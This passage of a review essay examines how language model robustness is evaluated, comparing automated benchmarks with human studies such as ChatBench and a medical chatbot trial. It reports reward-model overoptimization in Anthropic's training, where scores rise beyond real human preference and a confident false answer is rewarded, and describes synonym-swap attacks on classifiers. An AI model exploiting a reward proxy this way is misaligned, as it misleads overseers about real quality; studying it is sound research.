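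They describe a rigorous test of whether this is happening. The researchers save copies of the language model at several points during its training, including the start, and crowdworkers compare the copies' answers. They convert the workers' choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Then they check whether the ratings rise as fast as the reward model's scores.

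Suppose the average score has risen by 2 points since the start of training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people should prefer the new copy about 88% of the time. If they actually prefer it 70% of the time, the improvement corresponds to a difference of only

$$\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.85,$$

so more than half of the apparent gain is an error of the reward model.

Bai and colleagues write that collecting the extra human data "can be slow and expensive", so they also used an automated substitute. They split their existing comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score well on one reward model and used the other to check its progress. The two sets of scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the reward model used in training began to give higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were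 more robust than smaller ones.

Bai and colleagues call the results of this substitute "not conclusive", because both reward models may fail in the same way. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers, who followed the same instructions. If these workers tend to miss subtle errors in confident answers, both reward models will learn to reward such errors, so they will agree even when both are wrong.

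One example suggests that this concern was justified. For a question about American presidential elections, the researchers wrote one answer that admitted ignorance and another that claimed to have searched the web and gave wrong figures for the Electoral College. The reward models scored the false answer much higher. But that answer was unlike the model-written answers used to train them, so the example does not show how often such mistakes occurred in practice.

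They also ran the human test. Crowdworkers' ratings rose considerably during training but did not match the reward model's predictions. According to a further analysis, distribution shift explained a significant part of this mismatch. The automated test could detect disagreement between two reward models, but measuring how far the scores had moved from people's actual preferences required the human test.

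Anthropic was collecting fresh human comparisons for training roughly every week, and one of its experiments used a dataset of about 44,000 comparisons. A company that buys human judgement on this scale to train a model can afford some of it for testing. University groups have less choice, and many of the researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed felt that building large systems was already beyond academic means.

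Some kinds of human evaluation cost more than rating answers does. *Under the radar?* (2024), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, draws on the literature and on interviews with 16 experts. It describes red teaming as expensive and slow, and says that people with the right expertise are hard to recruit and that the work can harm their wellbeing.

Speed matters because models change quickly. Gururaja and colleagues heard that researchers spent about 20 years improving on part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on, while newer benchmarks can be "solved" within months. A human study that takes half a year may describe a model that people have stopped using. An automated test can be rerun on the new model overnight, but this advantage shrinks if the test soon becomes too easy.

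Cost and speed are therefore good reasons to automate the parts of a test that researchers must repeat often, but much weaker reasons to leave people out entirely. Checking a sample of the altered questions takes little work compared with rating every answer, and researchers have to do it only once. They can also run a small human study to check whether the automatic score is a good substitute for human judgment, as Anthropic did.

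### Publication and marketing

Researchers also choose benchmarks for less scientific reasons. Participants in Gururaja and colleagues' study felt that a better benchmark score was the only result in NLP that reviewers accepted without further justification. One said that the typical paper had to gain another 2% and get the bold figure in the table. A study of how people use a model has no such obvious number to report, and the researchers first have to persuade reviewers that their question was worth asking.

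The pace of publishing makes the problem worse. Participants described reviewers as increasingly junior and under pressure to publish a lot themselves. Unusual methods take longer to set up, so the researchers with the most to lose have good reason to avoid them.

Participants also described a cycle in which researchers first publish many papers applying a new method to one task after another, then turn to its flaws when the easy successes run out. Robustness research fits into this later stage, but it can follow the same incentives by producing another benchmark. Participants thought the field respected dataset creation more than it used to. A researcher who wants to criticise existing scores can therefore publish a new benchmark more easily than a study with people.

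Companies have a commercial version of the same incentive. *Constructing Capabilities* (Grill, 2024) describes how Google launched its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023 with results from 32 academic benchmarks and claimed the best result to date on 30 of them. Google presented the model's "general" capability as a single score, 90% on a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI had also promoted GPT-4 with academic benchmarks, including this one.

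Live demonstrations are riskier for companies than benchmarks, whose results they can see in advance and publish selectively. Grill recalls that an error in a public presentation of Google's chatbot Bard wiped about $100 billion off the company's market value in one day. He considers it a conflict of interest that those who profit from a favourable result also control much of the testing. His analysis of public material, such as announcements and news reports, shows how companies use scores, but not that marketing causes academics to choose the same tests.

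Human judgements can also yield a simple number, so marketing does not always favour automated tests over human ones. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on the evaluation of generative AI, gives the example of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. The paper reported a "win rate", which reduced many people's preferences to one figure. Adding people to an evaluation will not solve the problem if the researchers keep only an average.

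Rewards from reviewers and investors help explain why benchmarks are popular, but those rewards do not make a benchmark a better measure of robustness. A result that is easy to publish or advertise can still be right, but it needs support from something other than its popularity.

### Shared software and habit

One participant recalled that before NLP had common software, researchers spent about 90% of their time rebuilding the methods in other people's papers. Now they download models and code from shared libraries. Gururaja and colleagues call the result a "software lottery", because a method's success depends partly on whether popular software supports it. One participant told them that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Of the papers in the association's archive from 2021, 46.7% cited BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Not all of these papers used BERT, but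 no other work was cited nearly as often.

The same is probably true of evaluation. A researcher can download a benchmark and run it in an afternoon, but a study with people requires recruitment, instructions, consent and often approval from an ethics board. Gururaja and colleagues had to do all this for their 26 interviews, and each interview also needed a note-taker. Software catalogues of ready-made perturbations now make automated robustness tests even easier.

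Participants said that sharing software had made results easier to reproduce and had cut the time new students needed to get started from six months to a few weeks. But sharing software also spreads errors. One participant had used a popular piece of evaluation code with an unstated assumption about its input format, which hugely inflated the scores on a well-known dataset. Researchers tend to trust widely used libraries, so such a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time.

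Reusing a good tool saves researchers from repeating work, but habit is a poor reason to keep using it when the available software determines the research question. For example, a library that can insert typos into 10,000 questions makes it tempting to study typos, even if the model's users have more trouble explaining what they want than avoiding typos.

### Rules that ask for benchmarks

Lawmakers have started to ask for benchmarks as well. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to work with organisations that specialise in measurement to encourage the development of "benchmarks and measurement methodologies" for these qualities.

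This requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, but doesn't require companies to use them, and "measurement methodologies" could include tests with people. Article 15(4) names interaction with people as a source of the errors and faults that a high-risk system should withstand, so a company that wanted to show such resilience would have a good argument for watching people use its system.

Different rules apply to foundation models themselves. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them for "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms, and must include adversarial testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that regulators also need tests designed for particular applications and should state more clearly what they want to learn from an evaluation. It found that existing tests seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the public interest.

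The Act is too recent to explain a habit that NLP researchers formed decades earlier. It may strengthen that habit, because companies will look for a standard procedure they can document and repeat. Standard tests also make sense for regulators, who have a legitimate interest in treating companies alike. But a standard that contains only automated tests would omit part of what the Act describes.

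### The scientific case for shared tests

Benchmarks also have a scientific justification, apart from cost and convenience. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), the statistician David Donoho attributes much of the rapid progress in machine learning to "frictionless reproducibility", in which researchers share data and code and compete on a common task with an agreed measure of success. Other researchers can then rerun results they doubt and build on earlier work.

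In the dispute over GSM-Symbolic, for example, Długosz and colleagues could challenge the original conclusions because they could rerun the test with the same problems and many of the same models. If the original claim had depended on what several hundred people did with a chatbot in 2024, nobody could have repeated the test so exactly.

Reproducing a result requires access to the model as well as the questions. Most people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed doubted the scientific value of experiments on models that researchers can use only through a company's online service. The company may change such a model without notice, and outsiders cannot inspect it.

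Public test questions can also leak into training data. To limit this, the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that governments keep some of their questions confidential. But confidentiality removes the public's ability to check the results, which is the main virtue in Donoho's account. A trusted body could hold the questions and run the tests, though everyone else would have to trust the results it reports.

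The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that the order of models on a benchmark can carry over to new data even when their absolute scores do not. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on a public test, and 78%, 66% and 54% on fresh questions. All three scores fall, but the order stays the same. Researchers who only want to know which of two methods works better can therefore still use the benchmark.

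Tocchetti and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Miller and colleagues, who in 2021 compared models' accuracy on data similar to their training data with their accuracy on data from a different source. The two were strongly correlated across a wide range of models and distribution shifts, so a model that did better on the familiar data usually did better on the unfamiliar data too.

It is unclear how far this extends to prompt changes. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, some changes barely affected the models' ranking and others reordered it substantially, so researchers have to check whether a ranking carries over before they rely on it.

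Even a perfectly stable ranking would be enough to answer only some questions about robustness. A hospital choosing between three chatbots needs to know which one handles confused messages best, and whether that one handles them well enough to be used at all. The second question depends on the chatbot's absolute performance. In the example above, the best model's failure rate rises from one question in ten to more than one in five, and the ranking does not change.

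The defence is therefore strongest for comparing methods on tasks with checkable answers. Exact reproducibility does not help if a benchmark measures the wrong quality.

### What the critics want instead

Some critics deny that every task has a correct answer. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, approach generative AI from the humanities, where scholars expect a work to have several valid interpretations. Their examples include writing a letter, composing a song and talking with a friend. One can score any of these, but the score may miss what made the activity worthwhile. They also point out that standard tests tend to treat ambiguity as noise, although it is often a fault in an instruction but a strength in a poem.

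Kommers and colleagues accept that standard tests suit well-defined tasks, so their criticism applies mainly to creative work and conversation. They present a position rather than an experiment, so their paper does not show how often a better interpretation of quality would change the evaluation of a model.

Grill raises a related problem with the answer keys. Dataset makers often use the majority opinion of their labellers as the single correct label. The minority's view then counts as an error, and a model can get a high score by agreeing with the majority. Robustness tests that reuse such a dataset have the same problem, because they count a change from the majority's answer to the minority's as a failure.

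Johnson argues that static benchmarks cannot adequately evaluate generative AI, but she builds a different kind of benchmark in response. Her World Values Benchmark takes questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and freedom. She puts each question to a model in several wordings and estimates how likely the model is to give each possible answer. She then compares these probabilities with the shares of people in different countries who chose each answer.

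The answers that Google's 2022 model PaLM gave to a survey question about having homosexual neighbours were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. The benchmark treats no country's answers as correct, so it preserves disagreement that an ordinary answer key would remove. The survey provides evidence of what people believe, but the test is still automated, and the respondents never saw the model's answers or had a chance to respond to them.

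Many of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed similarly still thought benchmarks necessary, but nearly all found them increasingly insufficient. Some wanted tasks that matter more outside the laboratory, and one industry researcher said that most academic benchmarks did not represent real tasks. The Ada Lovelace Institute also recommends further work on evaluations, although it objects that current benchmarks are too static to evaluate conversations with a chatbot.

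Kommers and colleagues propose that benchmarks should include people, take account of cultural context, and be iterative instead of one-off. An iterative test could follow changes in how people use a model and would be harder to memorise. But if its questions and participants change every year, researchers cannot tell whether a higher score means a better model or an easier test. They could keep a fixed set of questions alongside the changing ones, so that part of each year's result stays comparable. That would cost more than a conventional benchmark, and somebody would still have to decide which questions to keep.

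## Do benchmark results hold when people use the model?

In an interactive evaluation, a person works on a task with a model, and evaluators score what the person decides or produces. Benchmarks score the model's answers directly, but here those answers matter only to the extent that they help the person.

Suppose a person $p$ has a task $t$, such as working out whether a headache needs a doctor. The person turns the task into a message, $g_p(t)$. The model $f$ answers, and the person turns that answer into a decision, a step we can call $h_p$. If $s$ is the score, then

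$$\text{benchmark} = s\big(f(t)\big), \qquad \text{interactive evaluation} = s\Big(h_p\big(f(g_p(t))\big)\Big).$$

In a longer conversation, the person and the model go back and forth several times before the person decides.

In the first step, people introduce perturbations themselves when they leave out facts, phrase things oddly, or ask a slightly different question from the one they need answered. The simulated user in Laban and colleagues' experiments imitated some of this, but a real person may not know which facts matter. Automated benchmarks omit the second step, where a person can misread a correct answer, doubt it, or remember only half of it, and so not benefit from the model's accuracy.

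### Medical decisions by the public

Health authorities around the world are considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised University of Oxford study published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested how well members of the public make medical decisions with a chatbot's help. Three experienced doctors wrote the test cases and four others reviewed them. Participants had to name the underlying condition and choose what to do, such as treating it at home or going to hospital. Some participants could consult a language model and others could not.

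Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, re-analysed the study and give these results:

| | Correct condition | Correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the complete case in one prompt | 95% | 56% |
| People using a model in conversation | 34% | 44% |

The language models almost always recognised the condition when they had the whole case, but people who used one did not do measurably better than people who had none. This is more worrying than the fall from 95% to 34%, since a tool can lose much of its accuracy in use and still be worth having.

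A careful reader of the benchmark could have predicted that people would have trouble choosing a course of action, because the models were poor at this even when they worked alone. A person who followed their advice perfectly would still have been wrong 44% of the time. But the 95% figure gave no hint that people would fail to identify conditions. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* notes that tests with simulated patients did not predict how badly people would do either.

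Raman and colleagues also estimated where the accuracy went. They started from the model's 95% on the doctors' prompts and replaced these with single messages written by the people seeking advice, which reduced accuracy to 83%. Moving from single messages to real conversations reduced it to 64%. The participants' own answers were right only 34% of the time, so the full loss is

$$95 - 34 = \underbrace{12}_{\text{people's own messages}} + \underbrace{19}_{\text{conversation}} + \underbrace{30}_{\text{from answer to decision}} = 61 \text{ points}.$$

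The first two losses come from $g_p$ and from how the model handles it. A better benchmark could detect them by using real people's messages and conversations. The third comes from $h_p$, and Raman and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure it without observing what people decide. By this estimate, even a benchmark that perfectly imitated patients' messages would have revealed only about half of the problem.

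Raman and colleagues treat the split as a rough guide. Making the two replacements in the opposite order might change the 12 and the 19, but not their sum. They obtained the 30 by subtraction, so it includes everything that stopped a correct answer in the conversation from becoming the participant's answer. Some participants may not have believed the model, and others may have picked the wrong condition from several in its replies. These problems have different remedies, but the subtraction does not separate them.

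Whether the last 30 points are the user's failure or the model's is also debatable. A good doctor checks that the patient has understood, and a chatbot could do the same. Newer models may well ask better follow-up questions and explain their answers more clearly, but a benchmark that supplies the whole case and scores only the model's answer would not measure that improvement.

### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

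Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, compared benchmark scores with real use on the same questions. After checking for errors, they used 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For the main study they recruited 650 online workers, who earned $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with help from an unnamed chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1-8B.

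Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot. They were also randomly assigned either to attempt each of the nine questions alone first or to be allowed to go straight to the chatbot. Everyone had to send at least one message but could otherwise use the chatbot as they liked.

The researchers also tested the models without people, collecting 50 answers to each question. In one version, which many public leaderboards use, the model could reply only with the letter of its chosen option. These scores differed from those of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points. In a second version, the model could answer freely, and GPT-4o extracted the chosen option. The average difference fell to 10 points. About half of the mismatch therefore came from an unnatural answer format, which researchers can correct without recruiting anyone.

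The remaining mismatch went in both directions. Compared with GPT-4o answering freely, people using GPT-4o were less accurate on 57% of the questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%. Llama made more mistakes, which gave people more to correct. As a result, GPT-4o's average lead over Llama shrank from 25 points to 9 when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they tried the question first. These figures might well change a company's decision about whether to pay for the larger model.

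Free-text scores also predicted poorly which questions people would get right with a chatbot's help, with a correlation of about 0.45 across questions. Only a little of the shortfall from 1 comes from the small number of people who answered each question. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people using the model had been as accurate on each question as the model alone.

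A benchmark assumes that the user enters the question nearly word for word, the model answers, and the user accepts the answer. Only 34% of the conversations went like this. Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model always got right by itself but a person using it got wrong. The table shows what the model had told the person in these conversations.

| What the model told the person | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1-8B |
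|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

In most of these failures, the person never received the correct answer. People had often asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out a fact that a mathematics problem needed. The way people asked could also help the model. On questions that the models almost always got wrong alone, nearly half of the conversations that ended well did so because the model had given the right answer.

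The losses in ChatBench thus came mostly from $g_p$, while in the medical study about half came from the step between answer and decision. One plausible reason is that the workers in ChatBench only had to match the chatbot's reply to one of four options. The patients' task was more open-ended, because a chatbot may mention several possible illnesses and people without medical training have little basis for choosing between them.

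The overall results also differ. When ChatBench participants answered a question alone and then again with the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Language models can help people with some tasks, so the medical result should not be generalized to all of them.

ChatBench still differs from ordinary use because its participants were paid to answer a dozen questions in a row, all chosen by somebody else. Another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations, so the percentages in the table depend on how accurately it did so. Both tested models are now old. Stronger models may be better at inferring what an incomplete question was meant to ask, although a missing number sometimes can't be inferred from the rest of the question.

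### When benchmarks do predict human ratings

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about benchmarks. They tested four versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 160 standard benchmarks and parts of benchmarks. They also asked people to compare each version's responses with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale. More than 2,100 annotators judged about 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer conversations, on topics such as soup recipes and the wording of a polite complaint. At least three people judged each pair.

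Most benchmark scores correlated strongly with the human ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues then fitted a linear formula to three of the four models and used it to predict the fourth model's human ratings from its benchmark scores. They repeated this with each model left out in turn, and most predictions were close to the real ratings.

The study used many annotators, but each correlation rests on only four points, one per model, so it must exceed 0.95 to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The models also belong to one family and differ mainly in size. If larger models do better on a physics test and also write more pleasing recipes, the two scores will rise together even if they are otherwise unrelated. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading too much into the predictions, because the sample is small and other models may behave differently.

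The exceptions matter most for robustness. Human ratings for safety, and for prompts meant to elicit dishonest or harmful answers, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into such answers, or that existing safety tests are not very good. Either way, a buyer who relied on the general benchmarks would have misjudged how the models behave under attack.

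Even if the strong correlations hold for other models, they are compatible with the results of ChatBench and the medical study. Hardt's point that models can keep their order while their scores change applies here too. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on a benchmark, and people who use them score 52%, 50% and 48%. Each human score equals

$$0.2 \times \text{benchmark score} + 34,$$

so the correlation is a perfect 1. But the gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 20 points to 4, so the choice of model would matter much less than the benchmark suggested. ChatBench shows the same pattern on a small scale, since GPT-4o stayed ahead of Llama on average while most of its lead disappeared.

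People also do different things in the two kinds of study. Schaeffer and colleagues' annotators read finished responses and said which they preferred, but a person can like an answer that does not help them. Other people had held the longer conversations, and the annotators did not have to make any decision that a response could affect.

Raman and colleagues describe a case where this seems to have happened. Abaluck and colleagues (2026) studied language models as assistants to health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The health workers reconsidered their diagnoses and choice of tests after seeing the model's advice, and they viewed the notes written with its help more favourably. But the advice did not make them better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. If the study had measured only the health workers' opinions, the assistant would have looked successful.

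Letting people use the model before they rate it does not fully solve this. In *Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had university students work freely with a chatbot for 20 minutes on a research task from a field they knew, then rate it from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Across 540 evaluations, xAI's Grok 3 came first, averaging 4.30, and OpenAI's o3-mini came last, averaging 3.91. However, o3-mini came second on how efficiently it helped, scoring 4.05 against 3.59 for Google's Gemini 2.5. The ratings reflect the students' impressions and don't show which chatbot led to the best research, because Guo and colleagues did not compare the work students produced with each one.

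### The interface and the user

An interactive evaluation measures the interface and the user along with the model. A sceptic could therefore argue that a bad result may only reflect a confusing chat window or careless participants, and that blaming the model would be unfair.

The objection holds for absolute scores. The 34% in the medical study came from particular people using particular models through a particular interface, and it would probably change if any of these did. The objection is much weaker for comparisons between randomly assigned groups. Participants with and without a language model should have been about equally careful and knowledgeable, so these qualities do not explain why the model failed to help. In ChatBench, all participants used the same interface and did not know which model they had, so the remaining difference between GPT-4o and Llama comes from the models.

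Careless users can still make two models look more alike than they are. If a share $a$ of participants use the chatbot's answers and the rest ignore them, the measured difference between two models is

$$\text{measured difference} = a \times \text{difference among those who use the answers}.$$

Carelessness explains at most part of the drop in GPT-4o's lead from 25 points to 5. If it were the only cause, only 20% of the participants could have been using the chatbot's answers. But participants in that condition corrected 54% of their earlier mistakes once they had the chatbot. A few of these corrections may have been lucky second guesses, but people who ignored the help are unlikely to have made so many.

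Benchmark results may not hold in the products people use, even when no people take part in the test. Researchers usually run benchmarks through an application programming interface (API), which software uses to send requests to a model. Most people instead use a chat website or app, where the company may add its own hidden instructions, filters and settings. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through both the API and the chat interface to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They took questions from nine benchmarks, repeated each question five times, and switched off memory and, where possible, tools such as web search.

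Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through chat, and results were slightly more consistent between attempts. For ChatGPT, the difference between API and chat was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 on the API. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat results through the API by adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions and changing the settings. This sometimes altered the scores but did not reliably close the gap.

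Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the API and the chat product used exactly the same model, because companies do not disclose this, so some of the gap may reflect different versions. Even so, an API score describes a product that most users never use. The 3.4-point gap is much smaller than the 61 points lost in the medical study. The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but companies' additions to their chat products probably don't explain most of what goes wrong when real people take part.

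Choosing which users to study is harder. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that language model users include students, professionals, people writing in a second language and people looking for mental health support. A result from paid online workers may hold for some of these groups but not others. This limits how far interactive results generalise, but leaving users out of a benchmark does not make its results generalise better.

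How much the objection matters depends on what an evaluator wants to know. An engineer who changes a training method needs to measure the model on its own, which a benchmark does well. A health service that plans to offer a chatbot to the public will deploy the model, the interface and the instructions together, to anyone who chooses to use them. Its robustness evaluation therefore has to include the interface and the users as well as the model.

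### Bringing evaluation closer to real use

Writing down the assumptions behind a benchmark is inexpensive. Raman and colleagues propose a short form for this, the BenchmarkCard, on which the designers state who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the necessary information, whether the test allows a conversation, and whether the model or a person makes the final decision. A hospital can then check each assumption against its own plans. Nearly every assumption behind the medical benchmark would fail this check. The form only identifies the gaps, so Raman and colleagues want developers to then test the doubtful assumptions and, where necessary, run a trial with people.

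*AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) argues for a larger change. According to the summary in *UpBench* (2025), it proposes that researchers stop testing AI only by itself and run "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. These evaluations are most informative when researchers also test the person and the AI separately. Let $H$ be the score of people alone, $A$ the score of the model alone and $B$ the score of both together. The partnership achieves something that neither could do alone only when $B$ exceeds both $H$ and $A$. In the medical study, $B$ was no higher than $H$, although $A$ was far above both. For GPT-4o on the mathematics questions in ChatBench, $B$ fell between $H$ and $A$, so the model helped people, but they would have done better to let it answer.

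*CentaurEval* (2025) applies this three-way comparison to programming. Twelve of its 15 best performers said they had relied on the AI strategically, and experts who read the logs found that strong performers had reasoned with it to find better approaches. It is hard to tell whether using the AI this way raised their scores, because skilled programmers may both score well and make better use of an assistant. The designers also built the problems to bring out the value of collaboration, so collaboration may help less with routine programming.

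In all of these tests, the researchers choose the task. Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue in *Contextual Evaluation of AI* that this is often a mistake, and that the best evidence comes from users who judge the output while doing their own work. People ask foundation models to summarise too many kinds of document for anyone to test them all beforehand, and the right summary depends on its purpose. One doctor may read a summary of a patient's history to find chronic illnesses, and another to check whether a new drug is safe. A summary that serves the first doctor well can endanger the second doctor's patient. On this view, advance tests can show that a model is bad but not that it is good enough.

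Users need help making such judgements because omissions are much harder to notice than errors. Doshi-Velez and Glassman suggest that software could group the material left out of a summary by topic, so that readers can check whether anything important is missing. They admit that a model which confidently omits the wrong things may also describe the omissions badly. They accept that testing in advance could be enough for narrow, repetitive uses, such as summarising notes for a single hospital department.

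Contextual evaluation is attractive for writing, planning and other personal tasks, where the user knows best what a good result is. It is riskier for medical advice, because the people in the medical study consulted a model when they did not know the answer. They could have said whether the conversation felt helpful, but not whether it had led them to the right condition. Results from users' own tasks are also hard to compare, so they are more useful for finding unexpected problems than for ranking models.

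The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried a compromise in its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The programme puts people and AI applications together in set scenarios to observe effects on users directly, according to NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The three scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder, each involved ordinary model tests, red teaming and field testing. NIST assessed the applications by annotating the dialogues and giving the testers questionnaires.

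Running all three kinds of test on the same application could show whether a problem that red teamers provoke also affects ordinary users. However, the pilot covered so few applications that it mostly tests the method. It also relies partly on questionnaires, which have the same weakness as other ratings if nobody checks what the testers achieved. NIST's report on the pilot lists unfinished work, including assessing robustness across a wider range of contexts and tracking measurement uncertainty. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for others who want to run similar evaluations.

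Some recent work tries to measure effects on people without involving any users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) had ten models hold 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults, and a model judge checked for behaviour that experts consider good or bad for people. The models avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests. These results are useful evidence of how the models behave, and exposing real teenagers to many of these situations would be unethical. But without real users, the experiment could not measure changes in anyone's wellbeing, so the link from behaviour to impact depends on the earlier research behind each criterion.

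A single session with real users has a blind spot of its own, since it cannot detect effects that build up over months. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose to measure a system's utility, which they define as the change in what a person can do because of it:

$$\mathbf{U} = \mathbf{C}_{\text{after}} - \mathbf{C}_{\text{before}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{C}$ is a list of measured abilities, such as how well someone makes decisions or how much they remember. The "before" score can come from before they started using the system, or from how they perform without it today.

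The choice of baseline can reverse the result. For example, a student might solve 50% of a set of problems before getting an AI tutor and, three months later, 80% with the tutor and 45% without it. The tutor now raises her score by 35 points, but her unaided score has fallen by 5 points since she started using it. A comparison over time also needs a control group, because students improve even without a tutor. If similar students without a tutor rose from 50% to 60%, the tutor has lowered her unaided score by about 15 points from what it would have been.

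Mondal and Bhardwaj support their proposal with 28 cases in which systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. They collected these cases to illustrate a problem, so the number does not indicate how common it is. Several involve older prediction systems, such as a hospital alarm that missed 67% of sepsis cases, rather than generative models. The proposal has not yet been carried out. Human studies are already slow, and following people for months would make them slower. The proposal makes most sense for tools that people use repeatedly to learn or practise a skill, because a good first session reveals little about the eventual result.

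Mondal and Bhardwaj's main example is an imaginary company considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The assistant passes 89% of a standard set of programming tests, and tasks get done 32% faster. Mondal and Bhardwaj would measure its effects separately on senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the people who use the finished software. If senior engineers gained 10 points on some skill and an equal number of junior engineers lost 10, the average change would be zero. Mondal and Bhardwaj therefore report each group's results separately and treat any overall score as an optional summary whose weights somebody has to choose.

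## Who decides which changes a model should withstand?

A wrong answer to an altered question counts against a model's robustness only if the alteration left the correct answer unchanged. Somebody has to decide whether it did, which requires judging what the question means.

The answer to "Who were the first people to set foot on the Moon?" is Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin. "Which astronauts walked on the lunar surface before anyone else?" replaces nearly every word but has the same answer. "Who were the first people to travel to the Moon?" changes only a few words, but the answer is now the crew of Apollo 8, who flew around the Moon seven months earlier without landing. A benchmark that treats the last question as a rewording of the first will mark a model wrong for naming the Apollo 8 crew and right for naming Armstrong and Aldrin.

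Let $a(x)$ be the correct answer to a question $x$, $f(x)$ the model's answer, and $x'$ the altered question. The benchmark reuses the old answer key, so it records a failure when $f(x') \ne a(x)$, but the model's answer is wrong when $f(x') \ne a(x')$. The two tests are guaranteed to agree only if the alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged, meaning $a(x') = a(x)$.

Bad rewordings do the most damage to the scores of good models. Suppose a share $u$ of the rewordings change the answer, and a model gets a share $e$ of the valid ones wrong. If the model answers the changed questions correctly, then

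$$\text{apparent failure rate} = (1-u)\,e + u.$$

With $u = 5\%$ and $e = 2\%$, the apparent rate is 6.9%, and nearly three quarters of the recorded failures are benchmark errors. For a weaker model with $e = 20\%$, the apparent rate is 24%, and only about a fifth of the failures are benchmark errors. This may be why stricter vetting removed a third of GPT-4.1's apparent fragility in the study by Faghih and colleagues but hardly changed the result for GPT-3.5.

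A change can slightly alter a question's meaning as long as the correct answer stays the same. Romanou and colleagues therefore define equivalence by the task, so an altered question is valid if its expected answer is unchanged and it still contains the information needed to reach that answer. A change can also preserve the meaning but alter the correct answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that labels passages as Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label.

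### Human checks of word-swapping attacks

Before language models could reword a question well, researchers attacked text classifiers with programs that replaced words with supposed synonyms until the classifier's answer changed. Morris and colleagues examined two such programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on reviews that a classifier labeled as positive or negative. In one review, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which was reasonable given the new wording.

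For each combination of program and dataset, the researchers took 100 successful attacks, and ten crowdworkers judged each one. The workers rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4 ("agree").

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits on how much a new word or sentence could differ from the original, until people on average agreed that the meaning stayed the same, and added a grammar checker. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews, and by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Much of the classifiers' reported fragility had therefore depended on changes that people would not accept. The strict automatic limits probably exclude some good substitutions too,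 so the true success rate of valid attacks may be higher than 5%.

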